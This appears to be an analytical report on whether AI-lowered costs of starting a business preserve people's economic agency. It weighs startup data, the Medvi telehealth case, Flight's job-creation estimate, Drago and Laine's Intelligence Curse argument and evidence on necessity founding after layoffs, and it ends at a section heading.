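# Does cheap AI-enabled business formation preserve human economic agency?

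## What starting a business takes, and what economic agency means

Starting a business means registering it, building something to sell, and finding people who will pay for it. Ten years ago, a laid-off office worker who wanted to do this usually needed savings, partners or staff, because few people can write software, advertise it and keep the books. General-purpose AI systems now do a large part of that work. In late 2026, the same worker can set up a company within days and have AI produce the code, advertisements and accounts, without hiring anyone. The question is whether this gives the worker real economic power when AI also threatens many of the jobs that used to provide it.

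Some people who lost their jobs to AI have gone on to run small companies. More than 100 technology companies cut over 115,000 jobs in the first quarter of 2026, and Garekar (2026), in *AI-linked layoffs in US spark new wave of one-person start-ups*, tied new tiny firms to the cuts. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Meet the AI founders using agents to build instantly profitable 3-person companies*, profiled Sam Brown, who lost his job because of AI and was president of Fathom AI nine months later. Journalists look for founders with a story, though, so a profile like Brown's shows that this is possible but not how many people manage it.

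### Which costs AI cuts

A new founder has to pay for setting up the company, for skills, for staff, and for the months before any revenue arrives.

Starting a business was already getting easier for reasons that have little to do with AI. Carey's *Stripe Atlas startups in 2025* describes how founders using Atlas, a service from the payments company Stripe, can form a company, open a bank account and start taking payments within two business days. Much of that speed comes from ordinary software and better procedure. Since January 2025, Atlas has let founders accept payments before the US tax authority issues their tax number, which spares founders outside the US a wait of up to five months in tax season. AI helps mainly with drafting legal documents and writing the business plan.

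AI makes a larger difference to skills. Fortune (2026) described a founder named Snyder, who had no technical background and wanted to sell fundraising advice to nonprofits too small to hire a consultant. Using Replit's AI coding tools, Snyder built a software platform that guides nonprofits step by step through setting up a monthly giving programme. Snyder did not have to pay a programmer or become one, but the work still took six months.

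Staff costs fall for the same reason. International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026) describes Claire Vo, whose company ChatPRD sells an AI tool for product managers and has more than 100,000 users. Vo is its only full-time human employee. Nine AI agents do separate jobs, such as answering sales inquiries and managing Vo's calendar.

Broader data show a similar pattern. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, compared neighbourhoods within Chinese cities before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, new firms in neighbourhoods with more AI know-how had smaller founding teams, fewer shareholders and a larger share of first-time founders. These changes are consistent with founders needing fewer specialists, less outside money and less prior experience. *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship,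 but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026) also reports that launches by solo founders grew much faster than launches by teams. AI is probably not the whole cause. Carey cites figures from Carta, which keeps ownership records for startups, showing that startups that hire within their first year now take nearly 49% longer to do so than in 2019, well before ChatGPT's release.

Some new companies now earn revenue sooner. Among companies that incorporated through Atlas in 2025, 20% charged a first customer within 30 days, up from 8% in 2020. These are Stripe's figures about its own customers, and Carey attributes part of the improvement to the change in payment procedure. The other 80% waited longer, and their founders had to cover their living expenses in the meantime.

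Forgone salary is an easy cost to overlook when starting a business. *AI助力一人公司创业遭遇现实困境* (2026), a set of interviews with founders of one-person companies published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, includes a 31-year-old software architect from Chengdu who left a large technology company in January. By June, the architect was working nine to ten hours a day, six days a week, and had two products but no users or income. The architect reported paying 150 yuan (about 20 dollars) a month for an AI subscription, far less than the half-year's salary given up, which AI does nothing to reduce. People who have already lost their jobs give up less by starting a company, which is one reason layoffs and new companies tend to occur together.

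### Which costs stay

Winning customers remains difficult. In the Federal Reserve Banks' yearly survey, small firms with employees named reaching customers and growing sales as their most common operational challenge, ahead of hiring (*2026 Report on Employer Firms*, 2026). AI can write a firm's advertisements, but it can do the same for its rivals, and strangers still have to trust the seller enough to pay. A product manager from Hangzhou told Huxiu about using redundancy pay and AI to build four products in quick succession. Nobody used any of them, and at one point the manager's account held 986 yuan. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports a similar pattern on a larger scale in Stripe's data. The median solo-founded startup on Atlas earned 23% less in its first six months in 2025 than its counterpart a year earlier, while the top tenth earned 19% more. The median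 may have fallen because AI brought in weaker entrants or because more sellers are chasing the same buyers, but these two figures can't show which.

AI also hasn't made licences and physical assets cheaper. A chatbot can fill in the application for a food truck's permit, but it cannot grant the permit or supply the truck. So far, AI has mostly made it cheaper to start businesses whose work is done on a screen. Cai and colleagues found that the arrival of ChatGPT slightly reduced the number of new firms in construction and manufacturing, while retail, business services and online platforms saw the largest increases.

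### Counting businesses and founders

The earliest official sign of a new American business is a *business application*, a request for an employer identification number, the nine-digit number that the tax authority uses to identify a firm. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Formation Statistics* count these requests after removing those made for other purposes, such as trusts and estates. An application records an intention, and many applicants never trade. The Bureau reserves the term "business formation" for something narrower: an application that turns into a business with a payroll. That creates an awkward gap for the present subject. A founder who runs a thriving company with AI agents and never pays a wage appears among the applications and never among the formations, exactly like a founder who gave up after a week. (Business formation has its everyday sense here, the starting of any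 business.)

The same line divides *employer businesses*, which have paid employees, from *nonemployer businesses*, which have none except the owner or owners. The Federal Reserve Banks' *2026 Chartbook on Nonemployer Firms* (2026) gives barbers, tax preparers, independent truck drivers and online sellers as examples of nonemployers. In its survey, which relies on volunteers rather than a random sample, nonemployers are less likely than employer firms to be profitable, and their owners more often draw on personal funds when money is short (64% against 54%). Solo founders and nonemployers overlap but are not the same group. A solo founder who hires two assistants runs an employer business, while two partners without staff run a nonemployer one.

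A *survival rate* is the share of businesses started in a given year that still operate after a stated number of years. It is a rough measure of success, since an owner may close a sound business to take a better job or keep a weak business open because they can't find a job.

People's reasons for starting a business matter as much as how many people start one. An *opportunity founder* starts a business because it looks better than the job they have or could get; a *necessity founder* does so because they lack an acceptable job. Researchers can rarely observe motives, so Fairlie and Fossen (2019), in *Defining Opportunity versus Necessity Entrepreneurship*, proposed classifying founders by what they were doing just before they started. Those who were unemployed count as necessity founders, and those who were in a wage job, in education or not looking for work count as opportunity founders.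 By this rule, roughly 80% of American founders and 90% of German ones are opportunity founders. The Global Entrepreneurship Monitor survey instead asks people directly, but Fairlie and Fossen worry that founders whose business is going well will remember having had a better reason for starting it.

Their rule is objective and easy to apply, but it misclassifies some of the people who matter most here. An employee who hears that AI will replace the department and registers a company while still on the payroll counts as an opportunity founder. So does a founder who had given up looking for work. A survey that interviews people once a year can also miss unemployment that falls between interviews, a weakness Fairlie and Fossen acknowledge. The opposite error also occurs, when someone who happens to be unemployed has a good idea and counts as a necessity founder. For AI layoffs, counting necessity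 founders as opportunity founders seems the more worrying error, because office workers often get notice and severance pay and can start a business before they are officially unemployed.

*AI exposure* is the share of the tasks in a job, firm or industry that AI can perform or assist. High exposure may mean that a job is about to disappear or get easier, and you can't tell which from the share alone. Not all researchers use the term this way. Cai and colleagues call a neighbourhood highly exposed if at least one AI patent application came from it between 2010 and 2019, which measures local expertise rather than tasks.

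An *AI agent* is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions, such as buying, selling or answering customers, with little human direction. *Artificial Intelligence and Entrepreneurship* (Fossen, McLemore and Sorgner, 2024) places AI on a scale from prediction to recommendation to decision. At a bank that lends to small firms, for example, software might estimate the chance that a borrower will default (a prediction), advise approving the loan (a recommendation), or turn the borrower down (a decision). Agents are at the decision end of the scale. An owner who uses AI for predictions is in a very different position from one whose agents set the prices, even if both pay for the same model.

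### Four tests of economic agency

Economic agency is a person's power to make economic decisions that affect their own life and the wider economy. This definition is too loose to check against evidence, so this report uses four tests as its working standard.

1. *Livelihood*: the business brings in enough income for its owner to refuse bad terms.
2. *Control*: the owner really makes the decisions.
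3. *Independence*: the owner can change supplier, platform or trade at a bearable cost.
4. *Collective weight*: many owners together influence what the economy produces.

Income matters in the livelihood test because it lets owners refuse work. Unlike a designer who owes this month's rent, one with six months' savings can turn away a client who pays late. The natural comparison for running a business is the owner's previous job. A salaried accountant, for example, had a livelihood and a fair amount of independence, since other employers also wanted accountants, but little control.

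The control test comes from the economic theory of the firm. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) start from the observation that no contract can cover everything. If a publisher hires a printer for a fixed number of copies and the book sells unexpectedly well, the owner of the press decides whether to print more, because the contract has no clause about a second run. Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding the *residual rights of control*, meaning the right to decide everything about an asset that the contract has not given away. Ownership in this sense does not depend on how someone is paid. An insurance agent on commission may be an employee or independent, depending on who owns the list of clients. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, by Hart, treats these rights like any other good, which one owner may hold entirely or several may share.

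Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed the idea to the power to exclude other people from the asset. They also distinguished the right to decide from the right to the profits, which often go together but don't have to. A person who collects a company's profits but decides nothing would pass the livelihood test and fail this one.

Grossman and Hart virtually equate ownership with the power to exercise control, though they allow that owners delegate, as shareholders do to a board. But an owner can hold the right to decide without using it. The sole owner of a company whose agents choose its products, prices and suppliers has every residual right in the legal sense but may not have made a decision in months. The control test therefore adds to their theory by covering what owners do with the right to decide, as well as whether they have it.

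Hart and Moore also explain the reasoning behind the independence test with an example about a yacht. A chef can spend 100 to learn a special cuisine and then provide a service worth 240 to a rich customer on board. No other yacht sails nearby, and no other customer wants the dishes. The chef cannot settle the terms in advance, so the parties bargain after the chef has paid for the training. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the customer to agree, and an even split gives each of them 240 ÷ 3 = 80. That is less than 100, so the chef never learns the cuisine, even though the training would make the group better off overall. If the chef owns the yacht, the chef can use any skipper, so only the chef and the customer split the value. Each gets 240 ÷ 2 = 120, which makes the training worthwhile.

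A founder who sells through one online marketplace, or whose product runs on one company's AI model, is in roughly the same position as the chef, with the marketplace or model in place of the yacht. The founder owns the business and has put months into it, but somebody else can shut off the asset that makes it valuable and can demand a share of that value for not doing so. The size of the share depends on whether the founder could switch to another marketplace or model. Hart and Moore also note that a buyer can stop dealing with an outside firm but cannot dismiss one of its workers. Likewise, a founder who dislikes a change to a rented AI model can leave the supplier, but a founder who stays has only whatever the contract promises.

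Collective weight can be judged only for owners as a group. A barber who sets the hours, earns a decent living and could move to another street passes the other three tests but has no noticeable effect on what the country produces. Millions of small owners together might have an effect, depending on their share of the country's output, spending and employment. The number of businesses is a poor guide to that share, because a dormant company and a large manufacturer each count as one.

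### Three views

People who disagree about cheap business formation mostly disagree about which of these tests the new owners will pass. Optimists hold that low entry costs keep people in charge, because someone who can start a business at will depends less on any employer. Others expect AI to push displaced workers into ventures that fail or pay badly. Fossen and colleagues concluded from the research up to 2024 that AI built to automate jobs probably raises the number of necessity founders in a region. A third group worries that successful owners may keep their companies and profits but lose influence as AI agents take over the decisions. This would be part of what some writers call gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation.

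## The case that cheap business formation keeps people in charge

Optimists argue that AI can lower a business's fixed costs, such as software and a bookkeeper's salary, which it pays no matter how many customers it has. When these costs are high, a business needs many customers to survive, which puts ownership out of reach for most people. If AI does much of the work that programmers and bookkeepers used to do, a business can survive with far fewer customers. More people can then own and run one, and the new firms can hire some of the workers whom large companies lay off.

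### How lower fixed costs make room for more owners

Suppose someone sells booking software to music teachers. Each customer pays $50 a year and costs $20 to serve, leaving a margin of $30. Fixed costs for staff and tools are $150,000 a year, so the business needs 150,000 ÷ 30 = 5,000 customers to break even. If AI cuts the fixed costs to $15,000, it needs only 500. A market of 2,000 customers, previously too small for even one such business, could then support up to four.

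Economists usually describe this in terms of minimum efficient scale, the smallest output at which a business reaches a low average cost. The average cost here is $20 plus the fixed costs divided by the number of customers. If $22 counts as low, AI lowers the minimum efficient scale from 75,000 customers to 7,500, which helps a newcomer compete with large firms. Before AI, a newcomer with 7,500 customers spent $40 on each, while a rival with 75,000 spent $22. If both adopt AI, the newcomer spends $22 and the rival $20.20. The gap falls from $18 to $1.80, which the newcomer could plausibly make up with better service.

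*AI-merican Exceptionalism* (Flight, 2026) puts this mechanism at the centre of the optimistic case. Frank Flight, an analyst at the large American trading firm Citadel Securities, argues that AI will let small companies compete in markets that far larger ones dominate. Flight supports this step with a theoretical diagram but doesn't measure how far any firm's minimum efficient scale has fallen.

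The fall in the break-even point also overstates the benefit to the owner, because an owner who only breaks even earns nothing. To take home $60,000 a year, the owner in the example needs 7,000 customers at the old costs and 2,500 at the new ones, a fall of about two-thirds, compared with nine-tenths for the break-even point. AI suppliers often charge by use, and if this adds $10 a year to the cost of serving each customer, the owner needs 3,750 customers. The example also keeps the margin at $30, although several sellers competing for the same 2,000 teachers would probably push it down.

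In *How agentic AI could reshape what it means to be a founder*, an article for the World Economic Forum, Ma expects founders to keep the vision and strategy and hand the execution to AI agents, so that a lawyer in Nairobi could compete with a large traditional firm. Ma compares the founder to the painter Raphael, who designed frescoes and left much of the painting to assistants, which let him run several projects at once. Ma also points to China, where a company law in force since July 2024 lets one citizen set up several one-person companies, and where local governments offer founders free offices and vouchers for computing power.

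One of Ma's own examples doesn't fit the comparison well. Alibaba's Accio Work, a set of AI agents behind more than 230,000 online stores, handles logistics and payments, but also market analysis, product ideas and negotiation with suppliers. Raphael kept the equivalent of those last three jobs for himself. An owner who hands them over may still be in charge, but has less to decide than Ma's comparison implies.

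### Altman's bet and the story of Medvi

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, was sure that a one-person company would someday be worth a billion dollars, which he called "unimaginable without AI" (Fortune, 2024). He said that friends who run technology companies were betting on the first year it would happen. Altman has a commercial interest in this prediction, since OpenAI sells tools that the founder of such a company would probably use. Even if he is right, one exceptional founder's success would not show that large numbers of ordinary people could become owners, as the optimistic case requires.

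In April 2026, Altman appeared to have won. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of Erin Griffith's New York Times profile, describes Medvi, a company that sells weight-loss drugs online. Matthew Gallagher founded it from his house in Los Angeles in two months, with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. Medvi opened in September 2024 and gained 300 customers in its first month. In 2025, its first full year, it had $401 million in sales and $65 million in profit. The New York Times checked these figures against the company's accounts.

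Gallagher's only employee at Medvi was his brother Elliot, and the company was on course for $1.8 billion in sales in 2026. *Sam Altman’s prediction has come through* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, counted Medvi as the one-person billion-dollar company Altman had predicted. It did so even though Medvi had no official valuation and two people, because the two are so closely related.

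Gallagher used AI to write the company's software and website, make its advertisements and answer its customers. The chatbot sometimes invented prices, which Gallagher honoured. It also transferred anyone who asked for a human to Gallagher's own phone, and more than 1,000 people got through.

CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, which sell ready-made services to firms that want to offer prescriptions online, handled Medvi's doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. As Medvi grew, Gallagher hired an accounting firm to replace AI accounting tools and a law firm to replace an online legal service. He also hired media agencies and two contract engineers. Medvi's largest expense was the fees it paid CareValidate and OpenLoop, followed by marketing and then software.

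The label "two-person company" therefore describes Medvi's payroll rather than the number of people who did its work. Gallagher avoided most fixed costs partly by using AI and partly by paying other firms for each customer they served. Those services would have been for sale without AI, since companies such as Hims & Hers Health had been selling drugs through online networks of doctors for nearly a decade.

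Medvi also paid outsiders to find customers. The newsletter Health API Guy describes court filings by The Offer, a marketing firm that agreed in September 2024 to refer customers to Medvi for a fee on each one. The Offer claims that this brought Medvi tens of millions of dollars in revenue a month. If that is right, a good part of the company's growth came from conventional paid referrals.

Reports on Medvi's conduct soon made the story look much worse. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, reported that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent the company a warning letter six weeks before the profile appeared. According to the FDA, Medvi's website falsely suggested that the company made the drugs and that the agency had approved or evaluated them. Medvi replied that the website belonged to a marketing affiliate and that the company had never received such a letter,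 although the FDA had addressed it to Medvi by name.

Buntz also found more than 5,000 active Medvi advertisements on Meta's platforms, many of them in the names of doctors who apparently did not exist, such as "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that Medvi requires advertisers to disclose when an actor or AI plays a doctor, and works to remove affiliates' ads that break the rule. A real doctor whom Medvi had listed on its website told the news site Futurism that he had no connection with the company.

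Several legal complaints were also open by spring 2026. Moneywise reported that consumer groups had asked the Federal Trade Commission in September 2025 to investigate Medvi and five other telehealth companies, and that a class action filed in California in March 2026 accused Medvi of profiting from spam. OpenLoop faced a separate lawsuit over weight-loss tablets that the plaintiff says have no proven way of working. The plaintiff bought the tablets through Medvi, which is not a defendant. Fierce Healthcare's *White-label telehealth provider, pharmacy sued over 'snake oil' compounded oral GLP-1* notes that the defendants have asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that compounding (a pharmacy's mixing of its own version of a drug) is legal.

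Medvi's market depends on the legal limits of that practice. American law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs but makes exceptions, including during shortages. The FDA declared the shortages of the two main weight-loss ingredients over in December 2024 and February 2025. Many sellers then added an ingredient such as vitamin B12 and argued that the mixture was no longer a copy. In April 2026, the FDA said that such a mixture may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents a significant difference for the particular patient. The FDA could therefore end much of this trade, whatever AI tools the sellers use.

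Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* urges scepticism about the whole Medvi story, and Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* dismisses almost all of it. The company's sales and profits still seem real, so it is good evidence that two people can own and direct a very large business if they can buy most of the work as a service.

One case can't show how often this happens, or how much of it is due to AI. Gallagher had been building websites since his teens and had already run a company with 60 employees, which never made a profit. He also entered a booming market and used misleading advertising. A better test would compare Medvi with other sellers that use the same platforms. The complaint against OpenLoop describes at least a dozen nearly identical storefronts, which could serve as the comparison group. If most of them stayed small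 while using the same AI tools, AI would explain little of Medvi's success.

Medvi is also a problem for the claim that new firms will absorb displaced workers. Hims had 2,442 employees and $2.4 billion in revenue in 2025. At that ratio, Medvi would have needed about 400 employees for its sales, but it had two. Employees of the platforms and agencies do some of the remaining work, but the comparison suggests that a company can reach very large sales without hiring many of the workers who need jobs.

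### Whether new firms can replace the lost jobs

Flight responds that smaller firms need not mean fewer jobs if there are enough of them. AI may even create jobs that would not otherwise exist. A small business might need an accountant, a supply chain manager and an office administrator but be unable to afford three salaries. If AI makes one person productive enough to cover all three roles, the business can afford to hire that person, and the economy gains a job, whereas people usually expect this kind of automation to eliminate two.

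To check whether this holds across the economy, Flight multiplied the size of a typical new firm by the number of new firms. For size, Flight used data from Sequoia, a venture capital firm, on American startups raising a seed round, usually their first substantial outside investment. The median number of employees at these startups fell from five to four in early 2023. For the number of firms, Flight used the Census Bureau's count of business applications, which has risen 24% since the launch of ChatGPT. Flight concluded that hiring by new businesses is now slightly above its level in late 2022.

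The published figures don't quite give that result. With applications in late 2022 set at 1, hiring was 5 × 1 = 5 then and is 4 × 1.24 = 4.96 now. Applications would have to rise by 25%, not 24%, to make up for the fall in headcount. Flight probably used unrounded quarterly data, but the conclusion depends on a difference of about one percent in a calculation that Flight calls "rough".

The larger problem is that the two numbers describe different businesses. Most people who file a business application never hire anyone, whereas startups that raise money from investors usually do. PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs* (2026) reports 5.6 million applications for 2025. At four employees each, these would mean 22.4 million jobs, over a third of American small-business employees by Flight's count. Flight multiplies the two numbers only to track change over time,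 so the implausible total does not by itself refute the argument. But the method assumes that the share of applicants who hire has stayed the same.

Cheap AI is a good reason to doubt that assumption. Suppose 10 of every 100 applicants used to hire five people each, creating 50 jobs. Applications then rise to 124, but all 24 extra founders work alone with AI, and the 10 who hire now need only four people each. Jobs fall to 40, a drop of 20%, while Flight's method would show almost no change. The evidence on solo founders suggests that many of the additional applicants don't plan to hire.

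The median is also a poor guide to total employment, because a few fast-growing firms can account for most of the jobs. The timing makes the fall harder to attribute to AI. It came one quarter after ChatGPT's release, when many of the startups raising money would already have had their teams in place. Flight acknowledges that interest rates were rising and demand for workers was weakening at the time, but thinks AI probably played some role.

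Flight has better evidence that AI spreads skilled work across the economy. It used 2.3 million employment records from a monthly government survey to test whether people in AI-exposed occupations were finding work outside their usual industry, as when a software engineer joins a law firm. This was true in several of the most exposed industries, but not all. Employment in these occupations also grew in cities that previously had few such workers. This fits the idea that AI makes some hires worthwhile for the first time. But Flight sorted workers by industry and place, not by the age or size of their employer. The engineers may have gone to large, old law firms, which would be good for them but wouldn't support the claim about new businesses.

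Citadel Securities has a commercial interest in the subject. The firm is a market maker, which earns money by buying and selling securities for other investors, and Flight's note recommends AI-enabled entrepreneurship to its institutional clients as a lasting investment theme. Sequoia, which supplied the headcount data, invests in startups and is Citadel Securities' largest external shareholder. According to its small print, the note is not investment research. Flight had also taken a public position before the note. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a February report in which Flight cited new business formation as evidence against a fictional scenario of mass white-collar unemployment. None of this makes the calculation wrong, but Flight and Citadel Securities had reasons to prefer its result.

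### Ownership as a defence against losing power

Even if new firms don't replace all the lost jobs, ownership might still protect people's influence. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that governments and companies invest in ordinary people largely because states need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need skilled staff. If AI can do the work instead, the powerful have less reason to care whether everyone else is educated, free or well off. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to end up with worse government.

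Cheap business formation could help even people who never start a business, by strengthening their position as employees. The Intelligence Curse argues that employees have bargaining power partly because they can leave and found a company. In the earlier example, an office worker on $60,000 who could win 2,500 music teachers as customers can refuse a pay cut, because the business would pay just as much. At the old fixed costs, the same customers would have meant a loss of $75,000 a year, and the employer could have ignored a threat to leave.

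Being able to start a business gives workers bargaining power only while their employer wants them to stay. If AI can do the job, the employer may be glad to see the worker go, and the new business then provides income but no bargaining power. Drago and Laine's proposed remedy is to keep people useful for as long as possible.

Drago and Laine use an ancient example to show how technology can concentrate power or spread it. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron was common enough to arm whole armies, so power spread. Drago and Laine want AI to spread power as iron did, and they propose to achieve this in two stages.

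Drago and Laine want developers to spend the next few years building tools that make people more productive instead of agents that replace them. They also want small businesses to be able to adapt an AI model cheaply to their own knowledge and taste, and to keep their data away from the large AI companies. This would give more people time to build up skills, savings and companies. Later, when AI outperforms people at most work, people would shift to owning, delegating and deciding what is worth doing. Each person would have AI agents that closely follow their judgement and earn income for them, which the state would tax as the person's own. Drago and Laine would also ban AI systems from owning assets or shares and from serving as directors, so that a human is always ultimately in charge.

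This plan depends heavily on price. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine worry about an AI system that can do most of a skilled job and costs about $20,000 a year. A company would readily pay that to replace an employee, but few individuals could afford it to start a competing business. They hope open-source models will keep prices down. Drago has a business interest in this approach as a co-founder of Workshop Labs, whose work on privacy-preserving AI he discussed in Future of Life Institute's *Breaking the Intelligence Curse (with Luke Drago)* (2025).

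Some founders have already moved past the first stage. Claire Vo's software company has nine AI agents and no full-time human employee besides her, and she mainly owns the company and delegates the work. That is good for Vo, but it shortens the period in which Drago and Laine hoped people would build up savings and companies by working alongside AI.

Their case is more cautious than Flight's or Ma's. They don't expect AI tools that boost human work to be a permanent solution, and they think democratic institutions must become stronger at the same time. They also expect AI to help more people reach the top of their fields while widening the gap between a few big winners and everyone else. They therefore want governments to prepare to share the gains, for example through a public fund that owns stakes in highly automated companies and pays citizens directly. Some citizens could use the money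 to start businesses.

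## The case that displaced workers are pushed into weak businesses

On this view, a boom in new businesses can be a symptom of lost economic agency, because people also start businesses when jobs get worse. If an employer replaces an office worker with AI and nobody else is hiring, the worker may register a consultancy because it is better than having no income. The consultancy then adds to the rise in new businesses, which optimists treat as a sign that more people can afford to own one, although the worker has fewer choices than before.

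Economic need can push a person into business while new technology pulls them in. Harvard's *Welcome to GenE* (2026), a post from the university's careers office, describes both happening to young people.

### When it pays to start a business

Economists usually treat starting a business as a choice between two incomes. In *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, Lucas (1978) used differences in managerial talent to explain why some people become managers and others employees. In a simple version of the model, a person starts a business if they expect to earn more from it, after the cost of entry, than they could earn in wages.

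Suppose 100 people can each earn a wage of 60. Their potential business earnings range evenly from 0 to 100, and starting a business costs 20. Starting one pays only for people whose business would earn more than 80, so 20 of them do.

If AI cuts the entry cost to 0, starting a business pays for anyone who would earn more than 60 from it, so 40 people start one. The 20 newcomers earn 60 to 80, which is more than their old wage.

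If AI instead cuts the wage to 40 and entry still costs 20, the threshold is again 60, and 40 people start businesses. The newcomers' businesses also earn 60 to 80, but after the entry cost the newcomers net only 40 to 60, less than their old wage.

| | People who start businesses | Newcomers' net earnings | Employees' wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | – | 60 |
| AI cuts the entry cost to 0 | 40 | 60 to 80 | 60 |
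| AI cuts the wage to 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 | 40 |
| AI does both | 60 | 40 to 80 | 40 |

Whether entry gets cheaper or wages fall, the number and quality of new businesses are the same. Either way, the average founder's business earns 80 before entry costs, down from 90, because the newcomers are less suited to business than existing founders. Evidence that new founders run smaller businesses than earlier ones therefore can't show that the new founders lacked better options.

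When wages fall from 60 to 40, the newcomers are still right to start businesses, because they net 50 on average and so recover half of what they lost. But the lower wage also weakens their position with customers. A founder who could return to a job at 60 can refuse any terms that leave less than that, while one whose best alternative pays 40 has to accept worse terms. The livelihood test is meant to detect this kind of dependence.

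Employers seldom cut pay by a third. Fairlie and Fossen point out that wages tend not to fall, so workers usually lose income through unemployment instead. Leaving benefits aside, a worker with a two-thirds chance of a job paying 60 and otherwise no income is in roughly the same position as one who can count on 40.

Their American data show two similar increases in business formation with different causes. Between 2006 and 2010, a period that includes the Great Recession, the number of people starting a business each month rose by about 85,000, and 63% of the increase came from people who had been unemployed. Between 2013 and 2015, the number rose by about 104,000, and people who had not been unemployed accounted for the whole increase.

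### Which kind of AI pushes people into business

Fossen and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI in their review. They link job-automating AI to necessity founding, and conclude that AI which transforms jobs without displacing people raises opportunity founding. Doctors are their example of a transformed occupation, because AI increasingly helps with diagnosis but won't completely automate the job in the near future. People in such jobs may spot new business ideas, and their rising pay makes small-scale self-employment less attractive.

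The most direct evidence in the review comes from an earlier study by two of its authors, Fossen and Sorgner, who tracked American employees monthly from 2011 to 2018. They used the legal form of each new business as a rough sign of motive, because founders with growth plans more often set up a corporation, which is legally separate from its owner, while people who need income quickly tend to stay unincorporated.

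Employees in occupations at high risk of automation were more likely to move into unincorporated self-employment. The effect was most consistent among highly skilled workers, whereas low-skilled workers more often became unemployed. Employees in occupations that technology was transforming were less likely to become self-employed without incorporating, and some groups, including older employees, were more likely to start a corporation.

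The results fit the prediction, but the data end four years before ChatGPT, and some of the exposure measures cover digital technology in general. The same system can also transform one person's job and automate another's. For example, a coding tool might make a senior programmer more productive and leave a junior one without work. The difference between skill groups seems the most important finding, because it suggests that many displaced workers never start a business at all.

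### Whether AI has made jobs worse

The argument also holds only if AI has reduced people's job prospects, and the evidence for that is mixed. According to Fortune (2026), employers cited AI in about 8% of the job cuts they announced in early 2026. That figure depends on employers' own explanations, and some critics accuse companies of blaming AI for cuts that correct earlier over-hiring.

*Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) found no decline in total employment in exposed occupations. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) that AI exposure rose between early 2023 and early 2026. Part of that gap exists because young people's employment held up in less exposed work such as healthcare. Palagashvili (2026) adds in *AI and the American Workforce*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee,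 that hiring in many exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release.

Studies that find no effect on employment don't settle whether AI displaces workers either. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule* (2026) reports that American adults spent only about 4% to 6% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026. It calculates how far employment would have fallen if employers had turned all the time saved into job cuts. If each occupation's AI use is proportional to its exposure, the main survey estimates cannot rule out even a fall that large.

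New businesses may hide some of the damage to the job market. The US government's household survey counts self-employed people as employed, so a worker who loses a job and becomes a freelancer leaves the total unchanged. In an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026), Palagashvili suggested that people who can't find entry-level jobs may be working for themselves and keeping the employment figures up, but had not tested this. The interviewer, Steven Davis, doubted that the shift was large enough to matter.

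### Why the new businesses may be weak

People who lose their jobs often have to spend the money they would need to start a business. *Aiming Low* (d'Astous, Garané and Scholnick, 2025) uses Canadian tax records to compare workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs with similar workers who did not. The displaced workers' annual pay fell by about $15,000 at first and was still below its old level six years later. They also became about five percentage points more likely to withdraw retirement savings.

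Spending savings while unemployed can reduce a worker's start-up capital by more than the amount spent. In the model of Evans and Jovanovic (1989), founders can invest only up to a multiple of their own assets, because lenders limit loans based on those assets. If the multiple is 1.5, a worker who spends $10,000 of savings on rent while looking for a job loses $15,000 of possible start-up capital. AI makes this less of a problem for a software business that needs little equipment, but it doesn't reduce the founder's living costs.

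Displaced workers' skills may also be poorly suited to self-employment. When a factory moves abroad, its electricians can still sell their skills to local households, but a translator who loses a job to AI and goes freelance is selling a service that customers can now get from the same AI. In the model's terms, AI has cut both the translator's wage and potential business earnings. Management experience may not help much either. D'Astous and colleagues found that displaced workers who had ranked high on their old firm's pay scale did no better as founders than those who had ranked low.

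Displaced workers may also crowd into the easiest trades to enter. In the Canadian data, nearly all the extra unincorporated activity after layoffs was in unregulated work, a category that includes retail, consulting and repairs, rather than in licensed professions. The data don't show that these new entrants drove prices down.

If it did, the effect could be severe. In the earlier example with a wage of 40 and an entry cost of 20, if competition cut everyone's potential business earnings by a fifth, they would range from 0 to 80. Then 25 people would start businesses, still more than the original 20, but even the most successful would net only 60, the amount they could all have earned as employees before.

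China may be an example of such a market. IANS's *Unemployed Chinese youth launching solo AI startups in a brutal market* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, says that people there set up more than seven million solo companies in 2025, about 42% more than in 2024. More than half reportedly earn under $1,000 a month. Some of these companies may be side projects, and without earnings figures for earlier years it isn't clear that crowding caused the low earnings.

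American founders also lose the benefits that came with their job. In the Hoover interview, Davis noted that people who aren't employees find it very hard to get the tax advantages of health insurance, and that unemployment insurance is built around employees. For example, a founder who leaves a job paying 60 with benefits worth 15 and then nets 70 has lost 5, even though their cash income rose by 10. This weakness comes from the law rather than from the businesses, so governments could reduce it. Palagashvili reports that by July 2026 ten American states had set up voluntary schemes for benefits that workers keep when they change jobs or clients.

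### Being pushed doesn't make a founder incapable

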